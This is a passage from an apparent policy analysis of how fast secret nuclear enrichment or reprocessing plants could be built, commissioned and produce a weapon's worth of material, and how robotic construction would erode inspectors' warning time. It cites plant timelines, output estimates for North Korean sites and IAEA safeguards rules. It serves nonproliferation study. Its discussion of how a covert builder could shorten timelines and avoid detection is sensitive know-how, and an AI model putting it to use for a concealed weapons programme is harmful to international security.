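Licensing can take years even for an experienced company. Orano has applied to build an enrichment plant in the United States, and World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026) reports that the NRC now expects to finish its review in June 2027. The NRC moved the date back after Orano asked for more time to answer the regulator's questions.

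In Ohio the regulatory and technical work overlapped, but the final stage was mainly technical. Centrus completed the NRC's readiness reviews in June 2023 and received approval to hold uranium, which World Nuclear News' *Enrichment operations start at US HALEU plant* calls the last major regulatory hurdle. The company then spent about four months on final system tests and other preparations. A secret builder would avoid the NRC reviews but would still have to test its machines.

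Centrus said that it had met every required milestone on time, which was true of the contract it signed in November 2022. An earlier contract, from October 2019, had called for first production by June 2022, according to Nuclear News' *Centrus Energy expects first HALEU production in October* (2023). Production started 16 months after that date. A company's statement that a project is "on schedule" is therefore useful only if the reader knows which schedule it refers to.

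#### Rokkasho's two long delays

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) began building the Rokkasho plant in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the delays before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 came mainly from a series of problems, some with equipment. In recent years they have come from a long review of whether the plant meets the stricter safety standards that Japan adopted after the accident.

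When the accident happened, the plant was already about 14 years behind its original target, so regulation can't explain the first half of the delay. The best-documented technical problem was with a furnace that melts the radioactive waste from reprocessing into glass. Tests began in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of this problem.

The second half is largely regulatory. The Nuclear Regulation Authority finished examining the basic design in 2020 and then turned to the detailed design. In August 2024 JNFL moved the target from mid-2024 to March 2027. One major reason was the review of how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). JNFL moved the target even though, a month earlier, crews had completed about 99% of the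 main construction work and operators about 96% of the tests with used fuel, by Aomori Prefecture's figures (2024).

In June 2026 Kansai Electric, one of the power companies that depend on the plant, still thought JNFL could meet the March 2027 target because it could do some inspections and building work at the same time. The newspaper Saitama Shimbun reported that on 3 July an official of Japan's energy agency told the governor of Aomori that completion might slip, and that the governor asked for a realistic new schedule. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *第592回核燃料施設等の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026) shows that on 7 September the regulator still wanted more work from JNFL on its test runs and inspections.

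Rokkasho is a poor model for a secret plant. It is a huge commercial facility in an earthquake zone. Its owner has less reason to hurry than most because the power companies' customers pay for delays, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024). The furnace that caused trouble treats waste and plays no part in separating plutonium. "Hot" tests like those at Rokkasho process real used fuel, so a reprocessing plant can separate plutonium long before its owner calls it complete. A state that wanted material for one weapon would have it at that earlier point.

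The plant is better evidence that big faults can remain after long and careful construction. JNFL had 13 years to find the furnace's problems before the tests exposed them.

Subtracting all the time that regulators took would also be a mistake. Reviewers sometimes catch errors on paper that would otherwise have ended up in the finished plant. Regulators also demand some checks that any builder would want, since a plant that leaks or breaks down makes no material. A secret builder who skips licensing therefore saves some time but risks trouble later.

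### Why testing is hard to speed up

Much of testing is often waiting, because operators have to run equipment long enough to see whether it is stable, and a larger crew doesn't make faults appear sooner. At South Africa's Y-Plant, an accident 29 months after the whole plant started running stopped production for almost two years.

Tests also depend on one another. Operators learn little from testing a complete system if nobody has checked its parts, because they can't tell which part caused a failure. Many of the tests on the critical path must therefore be done in sequence, and adding workers doesn't change that.

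Some of these steps need not be done in sequence, though, so better planning could remove part of the wait. JNFL had planned to inspect Rokkasho's furnace after a programme of emergency drills, but *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026) explains that the inspection could be done before the drills ended because it would use simulated waste. JNFL also found that it could do some other work during the drills.

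A test delays a project most when it breaks something, because if there is no spare, the project must wait for a factory to make a replacement. Even planned replacements can interrupt production. Under JNFL's January 2026 operating plan, Rokkasho will reprocess nothing from April to September 2029, and the company says the plan takes the timing of a furnace replacement into account.

The library from the earlier example shows how testing limits what faster workers can save. Suppose its heating system has to pass a four-week trial before the library can open. Each trial has an even chance of revealing a fault, which takes six weeks to repair, and the trial then starts again. If *q* is the chance of passing any one trial, the average time is:

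**average time = trial length ÷ q + repair time × (1 ÷ q − 1)**

| Change | Chance of passing each trial | Repair time | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Repairs twice as fast | 50% | 3 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Instant repairs | 50% | None | 8 weeks |
| Fewer faults at the start | 80% | 6 weeks | 6½ weeks |

Even if repairs were instant, trials would still take eight weeks on average. Preventing faults saves more time than repairing them faster, because each fault requires both a repair and another trial. Robots that only did the repairs would at best match the third row. Robots that also installed the system more accurately could bring the project closer to the last row, although the evidence on how well they do such work covers only a few simple tasks.

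### Whether simulation and experience could shorten it

The last row gives the strongest reason to expect faster commissioning. Engineers can test a computer model of a plant before the real one exists and correct mistakes without damaging anything. Automated monitoring could detect a small irregularity before it becomes a breakdown. An operator that has already started an identical plant knows which faults to expect. All of these raise the chance of passing a test the first time.

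The evidence is clearest for the effect of experience. Urenco has been adding cascades to its New Mexico plant, and World Nuclear News' *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant* quotes the company as saying that all of them have started ahead of schedule. WISE Uranium Project's *Conversion/Enrichment USA* shows that the last step has become short. Urenco asked the NRC for permission to start a new cascade on 9 May 2025, received it four days later, and announced on 19 May that the cascade was producing enriched uranium. Permission for the next cascade took 25 days.

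Urenco took ten days to go from request to production, compared with Centrus's four months of final tests, partly because Urenco had installed and tested the cascade before making the request. It was also adding one unit to a plant that had been running for 15 years, with working services and a trained staff, whereas Centrus was starting from nothing. The comparison supports the idea that a repeat unit starts quickly, and a government expanding a working plant might benefit in the same way.

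Experience has done less to shorten the time it takes to build a new plant. Urenco plans to start building another plant in New Mexico in 2029, and expects the first cascades to begin producing in 2032 and the last by 2036. It says it will use its proven technology on a site it already runs. The planned time from the start of construction to first production is roughly three years, compared with three and a half years or a little more for the original plant.

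Orano's expansion in France looks similar. World Nuclear News' *Uranium enrichers mark expansion milestones* reports that the company laid the foundation stone of an extension to Georges Besse II on 10 October 2024. According to Enerdata, an energy statistics firm, operations should start in 2028 and the extension should be complete by 2030. The extension would then start operating more than three years after the ceremony, even though Orano has run the same kind of plant since 2011.

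| Project | Start of construction to first production | Builder's experience on the site |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, original plant | 3½–4 years | None |
| New Mexico, next plant (planned) | About 3 years | 19 years of operation by 2029 |
| Georges Besse II extension (planned) | 3¼–4¼ years | 13 years of operation by 2024 |

The two later projects are plans, and a company that promises dates to customers has reason to choose dates it can meet. Neither company is in a race, and both could probably go faster if they were willing to pay for it, so these figures don't rule out a much shorter schedule. But the figures, like Iran's experience at Fordow, are evidence against the idea that repeating a design will shorten a project without a deliberate effort to hurry.

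The evidence on replacing real tests with records or models is mixed. For systems already in use at Rokkasho, JNFL proposed to rely partly on past inspection results and maintenance records. After discussions with the regulator in May and June 2026, it agreed to strengthen that approach, and in September the regulator asked it to consider more inspections of the equipment itself. According to its update of 28 July 2026, JNFL also decided to begin trial runs with solutions and liquid waste before the plant's official completion instead of after it. Its aim was to make the whole plant more reliable.

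A secret builder could accept weaker proof than a regulator does, but it would then take the risk the regulator is trying to avoid, that the equipment has changed in a way the records don't show. A simulation can also miss such changes, since it can only contain the faults its designers thought to include. A simulation should help most with a copy of a plant that already works, and least with a first plant, where the builder has no operating data to check the model against.

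### How long accumulation takes

Once a plant runs steadily, the remaining time is simple to calculate:

**accumulation time = quantity needed ÷ annual output**

A plant's output is the hard part to know. Lair and Lewis estimate that North Korea's enrichment plant at Kangson produces about 70 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. At that rate, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would take a little over four months. If the same quantity is counted as 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, it would take a little over four and a half months.

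Lair and Lewis made similar estimates for North Korea's other enrichment halls. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives VERTIC's later figure for the whole country, including the new building at Yongbyon.

| Plant or group of plants | Estimated output of highly enriched uranium a year | Time to make 27 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Kangson annex | 37 kg | About 9 months |
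| Second hall at Yongbyon | 49 kg | About 6½ months |
| Kangson, main hall | About 70 kg | About 4½ months |
| New building at Yongbyon | 73–98 kg | 3½–4½ months |
| All plants except the new building | 232 kg | About 6 weeks |
| All plants, by VERTIC's estimate | 375 kg | Just under 4 weeks |

With the new building included, Lair and Lewis's figures add up to 305–330 kilograms a year, 12–19% below VERTIC's total. The difference matters for estimates of how many weapons North Korea can make over a decade, but it changes the time to make enough for one weapon by less than a week, because every estimate puts that time at about a month.

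The uncertainty matters much more for a single plant. If Kangson produced half as much as Lair and Lewis think, it would need more than nine months to make a significant quantity.

#### The effect of a gradual start

The civil plants started below their full rate, whereas dividing by annual output assumes full production from the first day. At the end of 2012, Areva had installed a third of Georges Besse II's final capacity, according to Mining Weekly's *Company Announcement*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Areva launches commercial production at Georges Besse II North enrichment plant* (2013) adds that the first of the plant's two units was then operating at about 70% of capacity.

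Centrus is a small-scale example. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Centrus Produces Nation's First Amounts of HALEU* (2023) announced the first 20 kilograms on 7 November 2023, 27 days after enrichment began. At the target rate of 900 kilograms a year, 20 kilograms would take about eight days. The department then asked for 900 kilograms by the end of June 2025, which allowed almost 20 months for a year's production at the target rate.

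If a plant's output rises steadily from zero to its full rate, its early months contribute little. Where the plant is still building up when it reaches the quantity needed, the time is:

**accumulation time = √(2 × build-up period × time needed at full output)**

The table applies this to a plant with Kangson's estimated output. In the six-month case, the plant reaches full output before it has accumulated the required material, so the total time is the time needed at full output plus half of the build-up period.

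| Time to build up to full output | Time to make 27 kg |
|---|---|
| None | About 4½ months |
| 6 months | About 7½ months |
| 12 months | About 10½ months |
| 24 months | About 15 months |

In these illustrations, a year's build-up more than doubles the accumulation time. A secret plant might build up faster than a commercial one, which adds machines over several years as it wins orders. It could shorten the period further by starting with uranium that another plant had partly enriched, as Fordow did, or by having all its machines in place before it started. Even so, an estimate that leaves out the build-up gives the shortest possible time, as the fastest construction estimates do.

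The enrichment process can also add a delay. The Y-Plant ran for ten months before its operators could withdraw highly enriched uranium, whereas Centrus expected to withdraw its product within weeks of starting. The two plants used different methods and enriched to different levels, but Centrus is the better guide to this delay because most of the recent secret projects, like Centrus, have used centrifuges.

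#### Plutonium

Accumulation adds little time at a large reprocessing plant. At its design capacity, Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). At that rate it would produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, in about 11 hours. JNFL plans a slow and uneven start, but even the first year's output would be many times that amount.

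| Year from April | Used fuel to be reprocessed | Plutonium expected | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | None | None |
| 2027 | 70 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | 75 |
| 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 175 |
| 2029 | 90 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes | About 90 |
| 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 400 |

A secret plant would be far smaller, but even one with a hundredth of Rokkasho's design capacity would need about six weeks to separate 8 kilograms of plutonium if it had enough used fuel. The length of the last stage for plutonium therefore depends mostly on the fuel supply and on whether the plant works, and much less on the plant's size.

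#### Larger plants

Size matters more for enrichment, but each doubling of output saves less time than the one before. Doubling the output of a plant like Kangson would cut the time to make 27 kilograms from about four and a half months to a little over two. Doubling it again would save only about five more weeks. Building the extra floor space, obtaining the extra machines and getting them all running could easily take longer than the weeks saved.

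A larger plant is also easier for outsiders to notice. Analysts suspected an enrichment plant at Yongbyon partly because of the power supply and cooling equipment, both of which grow with a plant's capacity. A government that wanted many weapons might accept the greater risk of detection, since a large plant produces the material for each later weapon faster. For a government that wanted one weapon quickly, the extra capacity could delay the first significant quantity.

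Robots could change that balance by making a large plant quicker to build and equip.

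## How faster building would change warning time

If North Korea had built its newest enrichment plant twice as fast, the public would have had about three months' warning before centrifuges appeared there, instead of about 12. Testing and production would still have taken time, and some governments may have known about the building before the public did. But better satellite monitoring alone could not have restored the full 12 months, because the alert would have had to come about three months before digging began.

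### A worked example from Yongbyon

Beyond Parallel dates the start of work on the new Yongbyon building to mid-December 2024. The IAEA first spoke publicly about the building about 5.8 months later, on 9 June 2025. On 3 June 2026, about 17.6 months after work began, Kim Jong Un visited the plant and was photographed among its centrifuges. Anyone relying on the IAEA therefore had 11.8 months' notice before seeing installed centrifuges.

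Suppose robots had halved the whole build, including the fit-out, and the IAEA had still taken 5.8 months to speak. The build would have taken 8.8 months, leaving 3.0 months of notice. A 50% cut in building time would have removed 75% of the warning, because all the saved time comes out of the period after discovery:

**share of warning lost = months saved ÷ original warning = 8.8 ÷ 11.8 = 75%**

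After the centrifuges are installed, the plant must still be commissioned and then produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Warning time includes both stages, which robots might not shorten. The table adds two illustrative allowances for them. Both include four months to make one significant quantity, close to the estimates for this building at full output. The shorter allowance adds four months of testing, about what Centrus needed in Ohio. The longer one adds 16 months, the time Areva's French plant took to go from its first spinning centrifuges to commercial operation.

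| Time from installed centrifuges to one significant quantity | Warning at the actual speed | Warning with the build halved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 11.8 months | 3.0 months | 75% |
| 8 months | 19.8 months | 11.0 months | 44% |
| 20 months | 31.8 months | 23.0 months | 28% |

The faster build shortens warning by 8.8 months in every row. The later stages don't reduce that loss, but they add to the total time other governments have to respond. A halved build would leave three months for a response, or 11 if eight months of testing and production were still to come.

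Other governments would have less of this extra time if the state already held highly enriched uranium, because a secret plant would have less enriching left to do. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Iran has stored uranium enriched to as much as 60% in tunnels at Isfahan, and that the IAEA cannot say how much of it Iran has now or where it is, because inspectors lack access.

Some governments probably had more than 11.8 months, since even private analysts were already watching the site when the IAEA made its statement (Lewis and Lair, 2025, *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*). An intelligence agency that recognised the building when its frame went up in March 2025 would have had about 14 months. But a government that waited for firm identification would have had no warning before the centrifuges were in place, since the IAEA identified the plant only in August 2026.

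Assuming that the detection lag stays at 5.8 months may be too pessimistic. Grossi drew attention to the building because it resembled the Kangson plant, and faster crews would have made the resemblance visible sooner. If the lag had also halved, 5.9 months of warning would have remained, a loss of 50% instead of 75%. The loss would probably fall between 50% and 75%, because analysts need time to notice and interpret a building however quickly it goes up.

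The example also assumes that robots can do the fit-out. If they had halved only the five and a half months spent on the shell, the warning time would have fallen to about nine months.

The next table keeps the halved build and changes the date of the alert.

| When the alert comes | Warning left before centrifuges appear |
|---|---|
| 5.8 months after digging starts, as in 2025 | 3.0 months |
| 3.5 months after, when the frame was visible in 2025 | 5.3 months |
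| On the first day of digging | 8.8 months |
| 3 months before digging starts | 11.8 months |

Perfect satellite coverage could therefore recover at most 5.8 of the 8.8 lost months. Recovering the other 3 months would require learning of the project before construction begins, for example from a declaration by the builder or an intelligence source.

### When outsiders found earlier plants

Outsiders have usually learned of secret plants before the plants began operating. The table covers 12 projects and leaves out South Africa's Y-Plant, which the government announced, and North Korea's Radiochemical Laboratory, whose discovery has no firm date. Discovery means the earliest point at which the site was publicly exposed or foreigners are known to have been aware of it, even if its purpose was still unclear. Some agencies may have known sooner.

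| Plant | Start of work to discovery | State of the plant at discovery | Discovery to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Under 1 year to nearly 3 years | Under construction | 5–7 years |
| Kahuta | About 3 years from the decision | Not yet running | Up to 5 years |
| Pilcaniyeu | About 3 years from the decision | Not yet running, purpose unclear | 2–3 years |
| Taiwan's laboratory | About a year | Under construction | Never ran |
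| Tarmiya | 1½–6 years | Already bombed | None |
| Natanz | No firm date | Under construction | 10 months (pilot plant) |
| Fordow | 2–8 years | Partly fitted out | 27 months |
| Yongbyon hall, 2010 | 19 months | Running, by North Korea's account | None |
| Kangson, main hall | About 16 years | Long finished | Probably none |
| Kangson annex | Under 3 months | Under construction | 19–23 months |
| New Yongbyon building | Under 2 months | Early digging, purpose unclear | Not known |
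| Yongbyon extension, 2026 | Under a month | Under construction | Not known |

In nine of the 12 cases, outsiders knew of the site before it first operated. The exceptions are Tarmiya, the Yongbyon hall that North Korea chose to show in 2010, and Kangson. These figures probably overstate how often outsiders discover a site before it operates, since the table cannot include plants that nobody has found.

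Kangson has by far the longest lag, at 16 years. Lewis and Lair reproduce a 2002 satellite image of the main building under construction. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites a July 2018 article that revealed the site to the public. The lag applies only to public knowledge, since American intelligence agencies had suspected the site for longer, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA*. The image existed throughout, but few people outside government had reason to look at that spot.

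Once Kangson and Yongbyon were known sites, lags fell to months or weeks. The IAEA spoke about the Kangson annex on 3 June 2024, the new Yongbyon building on 9 June 2025 and the Yongbyon extension on 18 November 2026. In each case, crews had finished the exterior two weeks to two months earlier. Grossi made all three announcements in opening statements to the agency's board, so the board's meeting schedule may explain some of the delay. Outside analysts were quicker in all three cases. Zwirko (2026) notes in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that the news site's own analysts had reported the latest extension in September, the month work began.

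The older discoveries came about in more varied ways. An opposition group exposed Natanz, a defector helped end Taiwan's project, and inspectors identified Tarmiya after a war. Such sources can reveal a plant at any stage, including before construction. Faster building would leave less time for a source to come forward, but it would not affect a source who spoke up during planning.

A simple calculation shows the effect on discoveries that depend on time. If outsiders have the same chance *h* of finding a site each month, and the build lasts *n* months, then:

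**chance of discovery before completion = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ**

If outsiders had a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project, they would have a 60% chance of finding an 18-month project before it was finished, but only a 37% chance of finding a nine-month one. Doubling the monthly chance to 10% would raise their chance of finding the nine-month project to 61%. In this illustration, outsiders would need about twice the monthly chance of finding a site to keep up with builders who worked twice as fast. Even then, the average warning would be shorter, because the project would be finished in half the time.

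### Rules that require early notice

Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant, to give the IAEA notice before construction starts. The original Code 3.1 required this information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. That deadline gives the same notice however fast a plant is built, but inspectors may not learn of the project until the building is nearly finished.

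Early notice becomes more valuable as construction speeds up. In the Yongbyon example, a declaration three months before digging would have made up for all the warning time lost by halving the construction time. Planning a plant and preparing its site would often take at least that long, although AI could shorten the planning too. Early notice also lets inspectors compare the design with the building as it goes up, which is easier than working out the purpose of a finished building from outside.

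The rule is weakest against the states that cause most concern, such as Iran, which has refused to apply it. In its *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024), the Institute for Science and International Security notes that Iran broke ground on a power reactor without giving the required notice and announced several more while withholding preliminary designs. This made the institute worry that Iran would not report a new enrichment plant either. A state that openly announces a reactor is probably not trying to hide it, but its refusal to send the design makes it harder to tell a legal dispute from an attempt at secrecy.

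Builders also have to report changes to plants that inspectors already know about. Crisis Group quotes an IAEA complaint that Iran had substantially changed the arrangements for producing highly enriched uranium at Fordow without telling the agency in advance. The IAEA responded by inspecting the plant more often and more intensively. Iran's nuclear chief called the IAEA's report incorrect. Inspectors found the change without notice because they could still visit the plant.

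The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that gives the IAEA broader rights to information and access. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces it to 1991, when inspectors learned how much of Iraq's programme they had missed. It helps inspectors look for activities a state has not declared, whereas Code 3.1 depends on the state's own declarations. But it applies only in states that have chosen to accept it. The EU has called on North Korea to bring a protocol into force, which would achieve little unless North Korea also let inspectors back in.

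Declaring a plant achieves little if inspectors cannot visit it, as Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the inspection never took place. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but 17 months after the declaration, the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

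The IAEA (2026) asked Iran in February to let it examine the plant's design and check it on site. Four days earlier, Iran had told the agency that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran has an obvious security concern after two bombing campaigns, but without access the IAEA cannot rule out that work is continuing. The date of the plant's discovery is known, but nobody outside Iran can say how much warning remains without knowing how far construction has progressed.

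### Whether new technology favours builders or inspectors

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could help secret weapons programmes faster than it helps the people looking for them. Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither study specifically covers robotic construction, but their disagreement is relevant to whether inspectors could keep pace with it.

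#### An index of the race

Allison and Herzog represent the contest with two scores. One stands for how well technology helps a state build weapons without being discovered, and the other for how well outsiders can detect it:

**index = builders' score − detectors' score**

The paper's index starts builders at 20 and detectors at 50, giving an initial value of −30, which favours detection. The units are arbitrary, and the gap reflects a judgement that detectors currently have a clear advantage.

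The builders' score follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off below a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve monitoring after a crisis. In the ordinary case, the detectors gain five points in year three and four in year seven. In the ambitious "moonshot" case, they gain 12 points in year one and 10 in each of years three and six. Each point of advantage also counts for more in that case.

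A formula then turns the gap into a chance of detection. Detection is almost certain when detectors are far ahead, but the chance falls to a minimum of 10% when builders are far ahead. The model adds up the chances that secret programmes go unnoticed over a decade, assuming that states begin them at a rate of one every 20 years.

The paper checks that rate against four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about one new programme every 17 years. This counts only discovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

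The table gives the expected number of undetected programmes in ten years. In the last two columns, up to four times as many states attempt a programme once builders have a large advantage.

| Growth in builders' technology | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | About 0 |
| Doubles every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
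| Doubles every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Better detection removes almost all the risk if builders' technology improves slowly, but has little effect in the fastest case unless the extra attempts are counted. Allison and Herzog also find that when builders' technology improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. They conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want weapons than from better detection.

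The paper presents the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and its results depend heavily on the chosen numbers. Even the moonshot raises the detectors' score only to 82, below the builders' ceiling of 120, so builders who improve fast enough must win. The near-zero risk in the first row also depends on ending the calculation at ten years. Under the model's formula, the builders would overtake the detectors about four months later unless detection improved again.

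One of the paper's sensitivity results doesn't match its printed equations. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under their formula, the increase would reduce the risk by only about 6%, because a builder's best chance of escaping notice would fall from 90% to 85%. The mismatch weakens the claim that a small increase in the minimum would make a large difference, but it doesn't undermine the main comparison.

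The model also has no construction schedule. It estimates whether a programme escapes discovery, but warning time depends on how early the programme is discovered. A plant found a week before it produces enough material counts as a successful detection, even though other governments would have almost no time to respond.

#### Why the effects might cancel out

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. A state gains access to it, puts it to use, fits it into an existing programme, and then faces the reactions of other states. Weak industry, bad management and a lack of practical know-how can hold a state back in the middle stages, while export controls and better monitoring can limit the benefit in the first and last.

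Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's supply network, which many people think sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. The centrifuge plans that Khan took from Europe were incomplete and described a difficult design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its version, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves needed two years on average. Iran and Libya, which bought from the network, inherited many of the same problems.

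Intelligence agencies could also watch the network. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment of parts from the factory until governments intercepted it. Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges ended up helping efforts to stop proliferation. North Korea fits this conclusion less well, because it learned to make a better centrifuge itself and now has several enrichment halls. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not make that test happen sooner.

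He expects similar feedback from newer technologies. A plant using 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one using ordinary machines, and purchases of special materials could provide new warnings. AI can help a state design equipment and also help analysts find where that equipment is made.

#### Where the two accounts conflict

The main disagreement is over practical know-how. Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that his historical cases involved hardware that states struggled to absorb. General-purpose AI is already widely used in business, so a government would probably have people who know how to use it. AI might also supply some of the expertise that Khan's customers lacked. But they also lacked working industries and competent management, which access to AI would not automatically provide.

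Timing is the more serious problem for Montgomery's view. Khan took the plans in the 1970s, and governments broke up his network about three decades later. Monitoring may eventually catch up with robotic construction in the same way, but a state that can build a plant in months could finish one first. Montgomery could be right about the long-run balance, and Allison and Herzog could still be right about a dangerous period before monitoring catches up.

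Montgomery's framework is more reassuring if robots can do only part of the work. A state would still need to obtain them, adapt them to an unfamiliar plant and get equipment for them to install, and each step could delay the project or expose it. Robots that could do almost every construction job would weaken this argument, because a government could buy them for ordinary projects and learn to use them openly.

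### What could restore the warning

More frequent satellite images would help least at places analysts already watch. Commercial satellites can now supply high-resolution images daily, according to Allison and Herzog. At Yongbyon, 38 North traced the new building back to an image from 9 December 2024, but the IAEA spoke publicly about it six months later. Most of that lag came from recognising what the building was and deciding what to say publicly, so more images could have shortened it only slightly. They could help more at unfamiliar sites, provided people or software examine them.

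AI could do much of that looking by comparing images of a whole country and flagging new construction for a person to examine. This might have exposed a site like Kangson much sooner. There is still little evidence that it would work. Montgomery reports that one attempt to find nuclear activity by applying machine learning to news articles failed to spot known risks, but that test dates from 2021 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to current systems. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, reports that the IAEA is increasingly using AI to analyse data from its surveillance system, though success with that data would not show that AI can find undeclared plants.

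False alarms are likely to limit such a system even if it is accurate. Suppose it examines 10,000 building projects, one of which is a secret nuclear plant. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the plant and wrongly flags 1% of the other projects, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Each alarm would then have less than a 1% chance of being right. Analysts could quickly discard many of them with other information, but those that took longest to resolve would still need a visit. The Stimson Center also warns that AI makes convincing fake images easy to produce, so analysts will have to work harder to confirm where evidence came from.

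Earlier declarations could give more warning than any satellite, because states can make them before construction starts. Where modified Code 3.1 applies, an unreported enrichment plant is a violation even while it is being built, so other states can demand an explanation without showing that the builder wants a bomb. A determined violator would still not declare its plant, so the main benefit would be making undeclared construction easier to distinguish from the projects of states that comply.

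Inspections are the best way to determine what a building is for. Visitors found that Fordow had no centrifuges in 2009 and that the tunnels at Kumchang-ni were empty in 1999. Satellites could not have shown either fact. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that in February 2026 the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images but could not confirm what the activity was without access to the sites.

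Restored access would also protect warning time during the accumulation stage. The same PBS News report says the IAEA should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, and by November 2026 its inspectors had been away from Iran's bombed sites for about 17 months. If Iran has moved some of its stock, monthly visits to declared sites would not be enough, and inspectors would first have to account for the missing material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency is asking for "incremental steps". Partial access would be useful if it began with the enriched uranium and the uninspected plant at Isfahan, where the IAEA knows least.

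Governments would also have to decide faster. Heinonen estimated that confirming a violation would take at least three months, even at a known Iranian site. In the Yongbyon example, halving the construction time left three months before centrifuges appeared. Confirmation alone could take all of that time, leaving governments only the commissioning and accumulation stages in which to respond.

Diplomacy has rarely moved that fast. In November 2025 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States noted in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that the UN Security Council had reimposed six resolutions restricting Iran's nuclear programme. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that a year later the same four countries were still pressing Iran to readmit inspectors and accusing it of "stonewalling". On North Korea, The Korea Times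 reports that IAEA members expressed "growing concern" in September 2026, three months after Kim's visit to the new plant. The agency's annual conference had passed similar resolutions many times before.

Longer warning does not guarantee a better result, either. Foreign governments knew about Dimona and Kahuta years before either country had a bomb, but did not stop either project. Warning is most useful when governments have already agreed how to respond. For example, they could agree how long a state may refuse access to a suspected site before sanctions follow. Such an agreement would save weeks of negotiation after an alert, though members of the Security Council could still block it.

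Acting faster also means acting on weaker evidence. Montgomery contrasts two orders for aluminium tubes that analysts took as signs of enrichment. North Korea's order turned out to be linked to centrifuges. Iraq's was for rocket motors, but American officials had used it to argue for the 2003 invasion. An early demand for inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Military action is much harder to undo, so a shorter warning period makes it especially important to get inspectors into a suspected site quickly.
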